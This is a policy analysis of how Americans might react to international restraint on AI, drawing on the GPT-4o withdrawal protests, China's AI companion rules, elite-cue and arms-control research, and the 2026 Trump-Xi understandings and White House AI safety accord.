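Kreitmeir and Raschky measured what people did, not whether they approved of the ban. Many Italians may have welcomed the protection of their data, and those who missed ChatGPT could often get it back with a VPN, which gave them less reason to campaign. An agreement that covered every major AI producer would leave fewer foreign services to connect to, which would make it a more effective restraint but could also cause more resentment.

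### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Although the company called GPT-5 its most advanced model, users began protesting under the hashtag #Keep4o within hours, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option within days.

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a friend or companion, and about 13 per cent described depending on it for work or other tasks. One user said losing the model without notice was a huge blow to their creative business.

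Users also objected to having no say. Among posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7 per cent used the language of rights or fair procedure, compared with 14.9 per cent of other posts. Among posts that described the change as forced or imposed, the share was 51.6 per cent, though there were only 31 such posts. Posts about lost choice were not clearly more likely to express grief or attachment. A government that restricts a product may therefore face objections to the compulsion as well as to the loss, and better compensation would address only the loss.

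The protest lasted much longer than the first withdrawal. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 original posts with the hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026. Activity was highest around GPT-4o's final retirement from ChatGPT in February 2026. OpenAI had given about two weeks' notice this time, unlike for the first removal, but the protesters had had six months to organise and had less hope of a reversal.

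Wu used a language model to sort the posts, so the shares are approximate. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 per cent mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 29 per cent users' rights or the legitimacy of the decision, and 28 per cent the lack of an equivalent alternative. Of all posts with usable text, only 2 per cent were mainly about switching to something else, and another 8 per cent were mainly about changes to the model while it was still available. In September 2025, for example, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models during a conversation on a sensitive or emotional topic. So some users resented a safety measure that changed how the product behaved without removing it.

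The protesters were a small minority of ChatGPT users. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270. OpenAI (2026) reported before the final retirement that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, although the share was low partly because GPT-4o was no longer the default. OpenAI gave in to the protests in August but retired the model in February. A small group that cares enough about a product can win a delay, so a delay doesn't show that the wider public shares the group's anger.

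*The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) also found attachment to be more common among Japanese users, appearing in 78 per cent of 74 Japanese posts and 38 per cent of 76 English ones from the first two days. The sample is too small and too dependent on one platform to represent either public. Naito argues that attachment shortens the time companies and regulators have to change a system without a backlash. If that is right, it would be easier to limit a product before people have built habits around it.

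### China's rules on AI companions

China's new rules for humanlike AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover services that imitate human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction, but not services such as customer support, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). Providers must meet requirements on content, safety assessments and addiction, and give children and the elderly extra protection.

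The rules set conditions for these services, but some companies withdrew them instead. ByteDance and Alibaba ended the features in their Doubao and Qwen apps that let people create AI characters, and Yicai's *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features* reports that both cited uncertainty about the rules. Tencent had already withdrawn a similar feature in June. Users can lose more than a rule requires when its wording is unclear and companies are cautious. A vague international agreement could have the same effect, and people would probably blame its negotiators.

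These AI companion characters stopped working on 15 July. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* reports that millions of people had built relationships with them and had only ten days' notice. TechNode (2026) reports that users could read their old conversations during a transition period, but that the data would be unrecoverable after 15 October.

Yicai describes widespread dissatisfaction among users, and The Next Web's *ByteDance and Alibaba kill custom AI companions as China's new rules bite* (2026) mentions protests over the loss of chat histories. One user, surnamed Li, told Fortune (2026) that it was like being "forced to be separated by our parents". These press accounts of complaints do not show how many users objected. Parents worried about their children's use of companions may well have been relieved.

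### How far the cases support the hypothesis

In all three cases, some people who lost an AI product protested or tried to get it back. The GPT-4o case fits loss aversion best, because users complained even though they had received a newer model, GPT-5. But many said GPT-5 was worse at what they cared about, and people who believed that would object even if they weren't loss averse. Many GPT-4o users and Chinese companion users were also grieving for something they regarded as a friend. Withdrawing a spreadsheet assistant might annoy people for a week, as the Italian ban seems to have annoyed programmers.

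None of the cases involved a limit on development, so they can't show that people would resent one less. Polls offer some indirect support. In the Quinnipiac poll, 77 per cent of Americans said companies should slow down or stop, and few of them seem to regard slower progress as a loss. Limits on data centres, which would restrict the computing power available for future AI, are also popular. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 5 October 2026, 56 per cent of registered voters backed limits on building them. The Annenberg survey found that 49 per cent of Americans opposed new data centres in their area and 21 per cent supported them. But people also dislike data centres for other reasons, including noise and electricity bills, so these results don't measure attitudes to AI development alone.

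The distinction between development and deployment may also be too simple. A ban on AI weapons limits deployment but takes nothing away from most voters. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 57 per cent said the US government should not use AI to choose the target of a military strike, up from 49 per cent in August 2025. Whether people use the system themselves probably matters more. An agreement that restricted autonomous weapons and the training of larger models would not affect the assistants people already use, but if an agreement required companies to withdraw a popular model, its users would know what they had lost and whom to blame.

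### People who would see restraint as a gain

For people who expect AI to take their jobs, the loss comes from AI, not from an agreement to restrain it. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84 per cent of registered voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, compared with 74 per cent for competition from foreign workers, 73 per cent for large corporations and 60 per cent for illegal immigration. The poll included 3,526 registered voters and had a margin of error of 2 points.

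Fewer people fear for their own jobs. In the Annenberg survey, 41 per cent of employed Americans were somewhat or very worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. The share was 50 per cent among Democrats, 41 per cent among independents and 32 per cent among Republicans. The two surveys asked different groups, but the gap is large, and many people evidently see AI as a danger to other workers.

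Loss aversion would make these people more favourable to restraint. If the benefit of 100 in the example is a loss that the deal prevents, it is worth 2.25 × 57.5, or about 129, which outweighs the 82.6 for what they give up. The same deal can feel like a gain or a loss, depending on whether someone thinks first of the job AI might take or the tool an agreement might remove. This may be one reason majorities in both parties favour stricter regulation of AI (80 per cent of Democrats and 61 per cent of Republicans in the Reuters/Ipsos poll).

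Supporters who hope an agreement will protect jobs might be disappointed. A cap on training compute would not stop employers from replacing workers with existing models. It could slow later waves of automation, but that would not help workers who had just lost their jobs to current models. Leaders who sold an agreement as protection for workers would be promising something that most of the proposed limits aren't designed to provide.

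### Wide use and low expectations

The Annenberg survey, which interviewed 1,330 adult citizens between 17 February and 20 March 2026, found that 67 per cent had used AI at least a few times in the past month. Only 17 per cent expected its effect on the United States over the next ten years to be positive, while 42 per cent expected it to be negative and 32 per cent expected equal amounts of good and harm. So at least half of Americans (67 − 17) use AI without expecting it to have a positive effect on the country.

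Expectations were low in most areas outside medicine.

| Area | Share expecting a positive effect |
|---|---|
| Medical research and discoveries | 57% |
| Government effectiveness | 24% |
| Creative arts | 22% |
| The economy | 19% |
| Mental health and well-being | 17% |
| Household utility costs | 14% |
| US-China relations | 5% |

People who use AI but expect little from its progress should mind a limit on development less than losing their current tools. The survey didn't measure either reaction, though, and using AI a few times a month is very different from depending on it. Some of these users would hardly notice if their tools were withdrawn, or would switch to another product.

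People can be optimistic about AI and still want more regulation. Among the 7 per cent who expected AI to have a very positive effect, 43 per cent thought the government had done too little to regulate it, compared with 83 per cent of those who expected a very negative effect.

### Personal losses and the fear of falling behind

Politicians most often mention a loss to the country. When reporters ask why his government hasn't limited AI, Trump often argues that American companies would fall behind Chinese ones if it did. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who campaigns for AI safety, told Reuters that this concern is important but not "top of mind" for most Americans, who worry more about jobs, health and safety. He has an interest in saying so, but the polls on American leadership described earlier partly support him.

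An agreement affects personal and national losses differently. If both countries limit AI, neither has to fall behind, but people who used a withdrawn product still lose it. A mutual limit on development avoids the personal loss too, because people keep what they already have.

People also find out about the two kinds of loss differently. A user whose assistant stops working notices the same day, without being told. Hardly anyone can tell from their own experience whether China has overtaken the United States in AI, so for the national loss people have to rely on politicians, experts and the news.

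## How leaders, parties and experts shape opinion

Few people will read an AI agreement, and fewer could judge whether its compute threshold is too high or its inspections too weak, so most will rely on someone they trust. An elite cue is a statement by a politician, expert or organisation that people use as a shortcut to forming their own opinion. In *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues*, Guisinger and Saunders (2016) argue that opinion on international issues is especially open to such cues because these issues are far from most voters' everyday concerns.

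### How a cue works

Suppose a Republican senator who has spent years criticizing China announces her support for an AI agreement with Beijing. Listeners first notice who she is, including her party and her seat on the committee that oversees the armed forces, and then decide whether to trust her. Republicans may trust her because they share her party, and Democrats because the senator has seen intelligence that the public hasn't.

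Listeners may learn little when a senator who welcomes every deal with China praises an agreement, since he would praise a bad one too, whereas praise from a long-standing critic of such deals suggests that something in the agreement convinced her. If she is a Republican and other leading Republicans agree or keep quiet, Republican voters hear no opposing view from their party's leaders. If those leaders call the agreement a surrender, the voters have to choose whom to believe.

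Political scientists disagree about how much thought people give to cues from leaders, parties and experts. Some believe that people learn something from a cue, such as that a policy is safe, while others believe that people adopt their party's position without considering the details. Guisinger and Saunders describe evidence for both views. Hiscox found that an endorsement from Nobel Prize-winning economists raised support for trade. Berinsky found that party cues affected support for a hypothetical American military intervention in South Korea, while information about casualties had no clear effect. *Does Issue Importance Attenuate Partisan Cuetaking?* describes a study by Hill and Huber in which people who learned how each party had voted in Congress moved closer to their own party's position.

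According to the political scientist John Zaller's theory of public opinion, support for a government's policy rises among well-informed people when leaders of both parties agree on it. When leaders disagree, people tend to follow the side they already lean towards. The same AI agreement could therefore be broadly popular or split the country, depending on what the opposition says about it.

People also take cues from each other. Epicenter's *Elite Cues or Social Cues?*, from a Harvard research centre, describes an experiment in which respondents supported a foreign policy more when told that other respondents generally supported it, and less when told that others opposed it. The effect of cues from party leaders varied much more from issue to issue, and Trump voters cared much less than others about what party leaders in Washington thought. Hearing about polls that show large majorities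 for AI safety rules may therefore slightly increase people's support for those rules.

### When experts can persuade

In a 2012 survey of about 2,000 Americans, Guisinger and Saunders ran similar experiments on nine international issues. For each issue, one group read only a short description. Three other groups also read the same information about what many experts thought. The researchers described the experts as Democrats to one of these groups, as Republicans to another, and without naming a party to the third. Any difference among the three groups therefore shows how much the experts' party mattered.

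The researchers expected the results to depend on what people already thought. If most people did not yet share the experts' view and the parties barely differed, any expert would be able to persuade the public. If the parties were already far apart, people would listen only to their own side.

The table shows four of the nine issues. The experts thought the United States should not retaliate against China over its currency, should use the World Trade Organization (WTO) more to settle disputes, should adopt a cap-and-trade system to limit greenhouse gases, and should not bomb Iran's nuclear programme. The last three columns show how many points each message added to agreement with the experts.

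| Issue | Respondents | Agreed without a message | Experts of no stated party | Democratic experts | Republican experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's currency | Democrats | 13% | +23 | +16 | +12 |
| China's currency | Republicans | 8% | +16 | +18 | +20 |
| WTO disputes | Democrats | 19% | +16 | +20 | +4 |
| WTO disputes | Republicans | 13% | +23 | +23 | +34 |
| Cap-and-trade | Democrats | 58% | +1 | 0 | −11 |
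| Cap-and-trade | Republicans | 18% | 0 | 0 | +11 |
| Iran | Democrats | 60% | +3 | +2 | +7 |
| Iran | Republicans | 22% | +5 | +3 | +6 |

Changes of 7 points or less in this table could easily be chance. On China's currency, Republicans moved by 16 to 20 points whichever experts they read about, including Democratic ones. On cap-and-trade, where the parties started 40 points apart, only Republican experts made a difference. They raised support among Republicans by 11 points and lowered it among Democrats by the same amount, so overall support hardly changed.

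The fall among Democrats is odd, because most already favoured cap-and-trade. An endorsement from the other party seems to have made them suspicious of a policy they liked. Guisinger and Saunders call for more research on this. With so many comparisons in one survey, a few effects of this size could appear by chance.

On Iran, cues from Republican experts reduced the share of Republicans who favoured an airstrike by 14 points. More than half of that shift was to "don't know", and the rest was to opposing a strike. A cue can therefore weaken people's opposition to a policy without winning their support for it.

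The Syria experiment fit the pattern less well. The parties hardly differed, and over 80 per cent of people did not share the experts' support for military intervention, so any message should have had a large effect. The largest clear gain in support was only 9 points, among Democrats who read about experts whose party was not stated. Guisinger and Saunders repeated the experiment in August 2013, after a chemical attack in Syria, and found that none of the messages had an effect. They suggest that the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan had left people in both parties unwilling to support another. Someone who has lost a job to AI, or who relies on an AI product every day, may be just as hard for an expert to persuade.

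Alley (2023) found something similar in two conjoint experiments on military alliances. Cues from leaders of people's own party affected most groups within each party, but some individuals held rigid views.

### The advantage of hawks

A hawk is a leader known for a hard line towards rivals, and a dove is one known for favouring accommodation. President Nixon, a fervent anti-communist, improved relations with communist China in the early 1970s and was popular for it at home. This led to the saying that only Nixon could go to China. Mattes and Weeks (2019), in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, tested the idea in survey experiments.

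In an experiment by Mattes and Weeks (2018), 1,200 Americans read in April and May 2017 about a fictional president in 2027. In the scenario, relations with China were very tense and the Arctic was a flashpoint. The researchers randomly varied whether the president had a reputation as a hawk or a dove, and whether he was a Democrat or a Republican. Half the respondents read that he had withdrawn troops and cancelled military exercises in the Arctic, and the other half read that he had left things as they were. All respondents then said whether they approved of how he was doing his job.

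Compared with leaving things as they were, the peaceful gesture raised disapproval of both kinds of president, by 35 points for a dove and 12 points for a hawk. Respondents then learned how China had reacted. If China took advantage of the gesture, both presidents lost support, but the dove lost more. If China responded with friendship, the hawk became more popular, while the dove still lost support. Mattes and Weeks found two reasons for the difference. People were more confident that conciliation was in the national interest when a hawk chose it, and they saw a hawk who made peace as a moderate.

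These penalties are probably larger than those for a mutual AI agreement, because the fictional president gave something up before China had offered anything, while an agreement would bind both sides from the start. In Quek and Yeung's trade-war experiments, where the dispute was costly to both countries, most Americans approved even of an unanswered concession. The hawk's advantage may carry over better to AI, since it depends more on what voters think of the leader than on the Arctic. But a hard-line reputation may not be enough. In 2018 the political scientists Kreps, Saunders and Schultz doubted that Trump would have this advantage in his talks with North Korea.

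### Why a hawk's signature reassures people

Kreps, Saunders and Schultz wrote *The Ratification Premium*, which explains the hawk's advantage with a mathematical model of arms control and then compares it with historical cases. In the model, a politician judges an outcome by this formula:

U = (1 − m) + g × m / (m + r)

Here m is the share of resources that the politician's country spends on its military, and r is the share that the rival spends. The first part of the formula is what remains for use at home. The second is the country's share of whatever the two countries compete for, multiplied by g, which measures how much the politician cares about that competition. Hawks have a higher g than doves.

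Suppose both countries spend 25 per cent, and a treaty would cut both to 20 per cent. With an invented g of 1 for a hawk and 0.64 for a dove, the outcomes are worth:

| Politician | No treaty | Treaty, rival complies | Treaty, rival cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk (g = 1) | 1.250 | 1.300 | 1.244 |
| Dove (g = 0.64) | 1.070 | 1.120 | 1.084 |

The hawk gains from the treaty if the rival complies and loses if the rival cheats, so the hawk would not sign without expecting compliance. The dove gains either way, because the dove already wanted to spend less on weapons. Senators who don't know whether the rival will comply can therefore learn something from the hawk's signature but nothing from the dove's.

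A dovish president can solve this problem by winning the endorsement of a hawkish legislator who specialises in defence and is as well informed as the president. The endorsement reassures other legislators, but the president may have to make a concession to get it, usually more military spending in areas the treaty does not cover. This concession is the ratification premium. The endorsement is informative even if everyone knows about the concession, because the legislator would demand more for endorsing an unsafe treaty than a safe one.

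The historical cases fit the model fairly well. Richard Nixon and George W. Bush, both Republicans, had no trouble getting their arms-control agreements with Moscow ratified. Barack Obama, a Democrat, had to agree to a major modernisation of the American nuclear arsenal to get approval for New START, a treaty with Russia. Jimmy Carter, also a Democrat, came close to a similar bargain over the SALT II treaty before a series of crises worsened American views of the Soviet Union. But these are only two pairs of treaties, and they differed in their terms and timing as well as in who was president.

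If AI agreements work the same way, a president known as a dove might have to promise more money for military AI in order to win approval for limits on other AI systems. The agreement would then restrain AI less than its text suggested.

The model leaves out voters, partly because they rarely follow the details of arms control. In December 2010, just before the Senate voted on New START, most Americans supported the treaty, but 83 per cent had heard little or nothing about it. People with so little information may rely heavily on what their leaders say when a dispute reaches the news.

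Hawks do not always use their advantage to make peace. *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023), which also presents a formal model, argues that a hawk is better placed to reopen an agreement after an election because the other side will believe a hawk's threat to abandon the talks. If voters choose the candidate they expect to do better in future, a hawk may reject a deal that would benefit both countries, presumably because an open dispute gives voters a reason to keep the tougher negotiator. In extreme cases, the hawk may accept worse terms than a dove would.

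Foreign leaders' statements also affect opinion. Gottfried and Trager (2024), in *A Preference for War*, report a survey experiment on presidential approval in international crises. In certain conflicts, people preferred an equal division of what was in dispute. But aggressive words from a foreign leader lowered the president's approval for compromising and raised it for going to war. The effect may be smaller in an AI negotiation, which is much calmer than a crisis that could lead to war. Still, a Chinese official who boasted of outwitting the Americans could make an agreement less popular in the United States, even if its terms stayed the same.

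### Arguments count too

Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) tested whether loyalty to a party leader stops people from taking in arguments against that leader's position, in *Partisans’ receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*. According to MIT Sloan's *Americans are more receptive to counter-partisan messages than previously thought* (2023), more than 5,000 Americans took part in September 2021. All were Republicans who had voted for Donald Trump or Democrats who had voted for Joe Biden.

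The survey covered 24 policy issues, including foreign aid and tariffs on Chinese imports, and used 48 messages. On each issue, respondents saw their leader's position, a message with arguments and evidence against that position, both or neither. They then rated how much they agreed with a policy on a seven-point scale. For example, some Trump voters read that a Senate report had cast doubt on whether waterboarding produces reliable intelligence, and some of them also read that Trump supported waterboarding.

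The leader's position changed people's opinions, often by more than the message did. But the message had about the same effect whether or not people knew that their leader disagreed with it. Suppose, for example, that average support for a policy is 4.0, an argument in its favour raises this to 4.3, and the leader's opposition lowers it to 3.5. If loyalty made people ignore the argument, average support among those who received both would be 3.5. If they took both into account, it would be 3.8, still below the original 4.0. Tappin and colleagues found the second pattern.

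This finding is fairly secure because Brailey and Kelly (2024) independently reanalysed the data and got the same result in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*. But the respondents did not see the talking points from friendly media that usually accompany a leader's position outside an experiment. Other arguments might also have worked less well than the ones tested.

This result may differ from that of the cap-and-trade experiment, in which experts of no stated party persuaded nobody, because the two studies gave people different things to read. Guisinger and Saunders reported what experts believed, while Tappin and colleagues gave reasons and evidence. On an issue that already divides the parties, an explanation may persuade people when an endorsement alone does not. If that holds for AI, which neither study tested, campaigners would persuade more people by explaining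 how inspections catch cheating than by listing the scientists on their side.

### Message tests on AI

GovAI, a research group then at the University of Oxford, published one of the early message tests on AI in 2019. In *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, all respondents read that analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles. In the first, a senior national security official called for heavy investment to stay ahead of China. In the second, Elon Musk warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

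Respondents then rated two statements. The first was that the US should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this worsened the arms race. The second was that the US should work hard to cooperate with China, for example on common safety standards, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

On average, people weakly agreed with both military investment and cooperation, and their answers to the two statements were almost uncorrelated (−0.05). Only the article that quoted Musk had a clear effect. It reduced agreement with military investment by 27 per cent but did not clearly increase agreement with cooperation.

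The test can't show whether Musk made the difference. The article that quoted Hawking also warned of war and had no clear effect, so the speaker may have mattered. But that article also appealed to common humanity, which some readers may have found less convincing than a plain warning. The result could also be due to chance, since it was one clear effect among six comparisons. Musk's public image has changed a lot since then, so the same article would probably have a different effect today.

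The 2024 poll by America's New Majority Project tested an opposing message, the warning about Chinese leadership in AI described earlier. Support for rapid development rose by 14 points and support for limits fell by 16, so the warning seems to have led more people to switch sides than to become undecided.

The pollsters asked the same people twice and don't mention a comparison group that received no warning. Some respondents may have changed their answer because they could tell what the pollsters wanted them to consider, so the size of the shift is less reliable than one from a proper experiment. Respondents also heard only one side of the argument. In the University of Maryland's 2025 survey on autonomous weapons, people heard both the case for a treaty and the warning about enemies, and most supported the treaty.

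The warning about China affected some groups more than others. When asked which was the greater risk to American safety, 43 per cent of respondents chose the Chinese Communist Party becoming the world leader in AI over rapid AI development in the US. Only 23 per cent of Generation Z, the youngest adults, did. Before the warning, 66 per cent of Republicans and 64 per cent of Democrats supported limits. But 47 per cent of Republicans saw a Chinese lead in AI as the greater risk, compared with 37 per cent of Democrats. Questions about China may therefore divide the parties more than questions about AI do.

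### Test bans and the Iran deal

US Senate votes show how parties' cues to voters have changed. *The Ratification Premium* gives the share of each party's voting senators who supported each major arms-control agreement with Moscow, as well as the multilateral Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty.

| Agreement | Year of vote | Vote | Democrats in favour | Republicans in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | 1963 | 80–19 | 83% | 76% |
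| Intermediate-range missiles (INF) | 1988 | 93–5 | 98% | 91% |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | 1999 | 48–51 | 100% | 7% |
| New START | 2010 | 71–26 | 90% | 32% |

In 1963 President Kennedy, a Democrat, asked the Senate to approve a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. About three-quarters of Republican senators voted for it, so voters in both parties heard mostly support from their own side. In 1999 the Senate voted on a treaty that President Clinton, also a Democrat, had signed to ban all nuclear tests. Only 7 per cent of Republican senators voted for it, so Republican voters who looked to their party for guidance would have heard almost only opposition.

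Part of the difference comes from the treaties' terms. The 1963 treaty allowed underground tests, so the United States could continue to develop weapons, while the later one banned underground tests as well. The president's party seems to have mattered too. In March 2003, less than four years after the Senate rejected the comprehensive ban, every Republican senator who voted supported an arms treaty that George W. Bush had signed.

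Democratic and Republican voters disagreed over Iran's nuclear programme well before the 2015 agreement. In a 2012 survey by Guisinger and Saunders, 17 per cent of Democrats and 58 per cent of Republicans favoured an airstrike. Experts with no stated party changed few minds in either group, and only cues from Republicans changed Republicans' views. In 2015, Iran agreed with the United States and other powers to limit its programme in return for relief from sanctions. Scientists and former officials endorsed the deal to try to persuade the public, but no Republican in Congress voted for it.

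President Obama did not submit the Iran nuclear deal to the Senate as a treaty, so he didn't need a two-thirds majority. *The Ratification Premium* predicts this response to polarisation, because ratification is politically harder for Democratic presidents, which gives them a reason to avoid it. But an agreement without support from the other party is easier for the next president to abandon, as Trump did with the Iran deal in 2018. A ten-year AI agreement would have to survive at least two presidential elections.

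### What could divide the parties over AI

AI is still less of a party issue than most. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's early 2026 survey, majorities of Democrats (77 per cent), independents (72 per cent) and Republicans (53 per cent) said that the government had done too little to regulate it. The 24-point gap between the parties is similar to the gap on issues in the middle of Guisinger and Saunders' range, such as using an international tribunal for investment disputes. On those issues, experts of no stated party sometimes persuaded people, but experts from the opposing party did not. The comparison is rough because the surveys asked different kinds of questions.

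The gap becomes much wider when pollsters mention politicians. Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate in 2024, would have handled various issues better than Trump. On AI regulation, 73 per cent of Democrats and 8 per cent of Republicans said she would have, a gap of 65 points. That was the smallest gap of the survey's eight issues, but those on immigration, inflation and the economy were only about 10 points wider. AI regulation stands out more because 22 per cent in each party said Harris would have done about the same as Trump, compared with 6 or 7 per cent on immigration.

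People may disagree much less about an AI agreement when they judge it by its terms than when they judge it by the president who signed it. A president who puts his own name on an agreement and presents it as a personal triumph would encourage people to judge it by him.

Annenberg suggests that AI divides people less because it is a new issue on which the parties have not yet settled their positions. If so, the division could grow quickly. Cap-and-trade began as a Republican idea with wide support, but by the time of the 2012 experiments its support among politicians came mainly from Democrats. Guisinger and Saunders note that turning an expert view into a party dispute is a good way to stop it from spreading. Opponents of an AI agreement could therefore point out which party its scientific supporters vote for instead of refuting them.

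Supporters can cause the same problem by accident. Guisinger and Saunders warn that leaders who draw attention to an issue may also polarise it. If a campaign for an AI agreement featured mostly Democrats, it could lose Republicans who had been willing to listen. Early endorsements from leading figures in both parties, especially Republicans known for their distrust of China, would make this less likely.

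The parties would probably also disagree more about an agreement with China than about safety rules at home, since more Republicans see Chinese leadership in AI as the greater danger. That would be a particular problem for a Democratic president, who would need support from Republican senators and would be more likely to be seen as a dove. A Republican president might reassure those senators but lose some Democrats, even though most Democrats want more regulation of AI. Most Democrats also supported cap-and-trade, but fewer did after reading that Republican experts favoured it.

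## How Americans received the agreements of 2026

In 2026 Trump reached several understandings on AI with Xi and one with American companies. They give a first but unclear picture of how Americans react to real steps towards restraint, because they contained few firm limits and pollsters apparently never asked about them, only about Trump, AI and China. Most of the recorded reaction comes from politicians and analysts.

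### Beijing in May, Washington in September

At a summit in Beijing in May, Trump and Xi agreed to cooperate on guardrails for AI. The agreement left each government to decide what cooperation required, so it did not oblige either to limit any AI system. It also seems to have made little impression, because when Trump announced "joint guardrails" in November, KJZZ called this a new move from a president who had insisted that regulation would hold back American innovation and help China lead.

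The trip did not noticeably improve Trump's popularity. YouGov's *Donald Trump drops to record-low for his presidential job approval* (2026) reports that 34 per cent of Americans approved of how he was doing his job and 59 per cent disapproved in a poll of 22 to 26 May. That was the lowest rating of either of his terms at the time, but because it covers his whole presidency, it is almost no guide to how people viewed one item on a summit agenda.

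Xi visited Washington in late September. A week earlier, PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) observed that each country saw the other as the problem. At the summit, the two leaders agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, hold a dialogue on the technology, and speed up work on military crisis communications. Their governments announced the channel on 26 September. It gives them a way to handle an incident together but does not limit what either may build or use.

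Expert reaction was mild. CBS News reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued the new working groups because they could help stop disputes from escalating. The criticism was that the governments had agreed on too little, not that the United States had given too much away. By November the economist Guo Shan was more pessimistic, telling CNA that talks on AI safety had probably become less likely because a scandal over Nvidia chips had exposed divisions in Washington and left Beijing unsure whom to talk to.

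### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump announced a domestic accord with Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's main elements as internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The auditors are supposed to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended.

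The arrangement is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding", and Reuters pointed out that it specifies no consequences for a company that doesn't comply. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026), the White House was considering whether to turn it into binding regulation.

The companies accepted deadlines at a meeting with the administration on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026, each is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce how it will introduce controls that keep its models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards in place and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

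Outsiders will be able to check some of this, such as whether a company has hired an auditor. They will find it harder to tell whether the standards are strict, since the standards are internal to each company. The White House's list of deadlines includes no cap on training compute and no required delay before release, so a company could meet every deadline without slowing down.

The obvious objection to the accord was that it was too weak. Politicians as far apart as Senator Bernie Sanders, a democratic socialist, and Steve Bannon, a hard-right ally of Trump, had called for federal action, and Congress had failed to agree on a law. In a poll that Quinnipiac University released the day after the signing, 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3 per cent had a lot. Under an accord that leaves companies to supervise themselves, people have to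 rely on those leaders. But Quinnipiac asked about the leaders in general, and some people who distrust them may still think that an outside auditor is better than nothing.

The six-day Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 5 October began just after the signing. In it, 57 per cent of registered voters, including a third of Republicans, said the Trump administration had not taken the risks of AI seriously enough or at all, and 54 per cent said the same of Congress. Many may not have heard of the accord yet. There is also no earlier result for the same question, so the accord's effect on the 57 per cent figure is unknown.

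### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump met Xi again on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. Afterwards he told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together. He said he was open to reasonable rules, but not if they would destroy trillions of dollars of value. At a press conference on 20 November he announced that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails". The guardrails have no terms so far, so they don't commit anyone to more than further talks.

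The understanding on military AI is a little more specific. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it on CNBC the same day, and Frudd's *Bessent* (2026) quotes him. Bessent gave two versions of the rule. In one, humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, which would cover a decision about a single drone. In the other, no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement, which would allow a machine to make many smaller decisions by itself once a commander had launched the operation.

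The Chinese account is even vaguer. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, notes that China's foreign ministry wrote of keeping AI under human control but did not mention limits on military systems. It adds that Xi and President Joe Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. If Bessent's account is right, the new understanding extends that principle to other weapons. Udinmwen points out that the governments still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

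The understanding restrains armed forces' deployment of AI and takes no product away from the public, so there is little reason to expect the kind of anger that followed the withdrawal of GPT-4o. Americans might well welcome it, since a majority of voters told Reuters/Ipsos in October that the government should not use AI to determine the target of a strike. But it might not satisfy those voters, because a human is involved in the decision even when AI chooses the target and an officer approves it.

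On 30 September Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. In June Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, had introduced two bills meant to preserve human judgement and accountability as the military adopts AI. Congress has not passed either bill, so the restraint depends on what Bessent says the two presidents told each other.

### Critics of the Shenzhen trip

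Some Democrats thought the trip had achieved too little. Katherine Clark, the Democratic whip in the House of Representatives, complained that it had produced "nothing about AI safety", among other failings. She was reacting to a meeting between Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, and to the short declaration it produced. The Korea Times' *Trump faces tumult at home after Xi-Putin 'embarrassment'* (2026) reported her remark before Trump's press conference began, so she was not judging the joint guardrails. Her comment still shows that a leading Democrat was ready to attack Trump for doing too little on AI safety. Her party therefore has some room to support a stronger agreement, although it could also call any agreement he signs inadequate.

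Others objected to how friendly Trump had been. The Straits Times' *Trump’s camaraderie with Xi and Putin draws pushback at home* quotes Kori Schake of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, who served in the George W. Bush administration. She said the summit had let Russia escape isolation and let China preside without any mention of its conduct towards American technology firms. According to the same article, Trump passed up a chance to confront Xi over alleged Chinese efforts to obtain advanced American AI chips.

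The charge that Trump was soft on chips is only partly fair. Three days before he met Xi, the Commerce Department tightened its export rules to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. The new rule took effect on the day of the meeting. At his press conference Trump said that he wanted to sell China only older chips and could accept selling none. But according to US media reports that CNA cites, he had also put off tougher limits, and he told reporters that he didn't want to insult China just before arriving.

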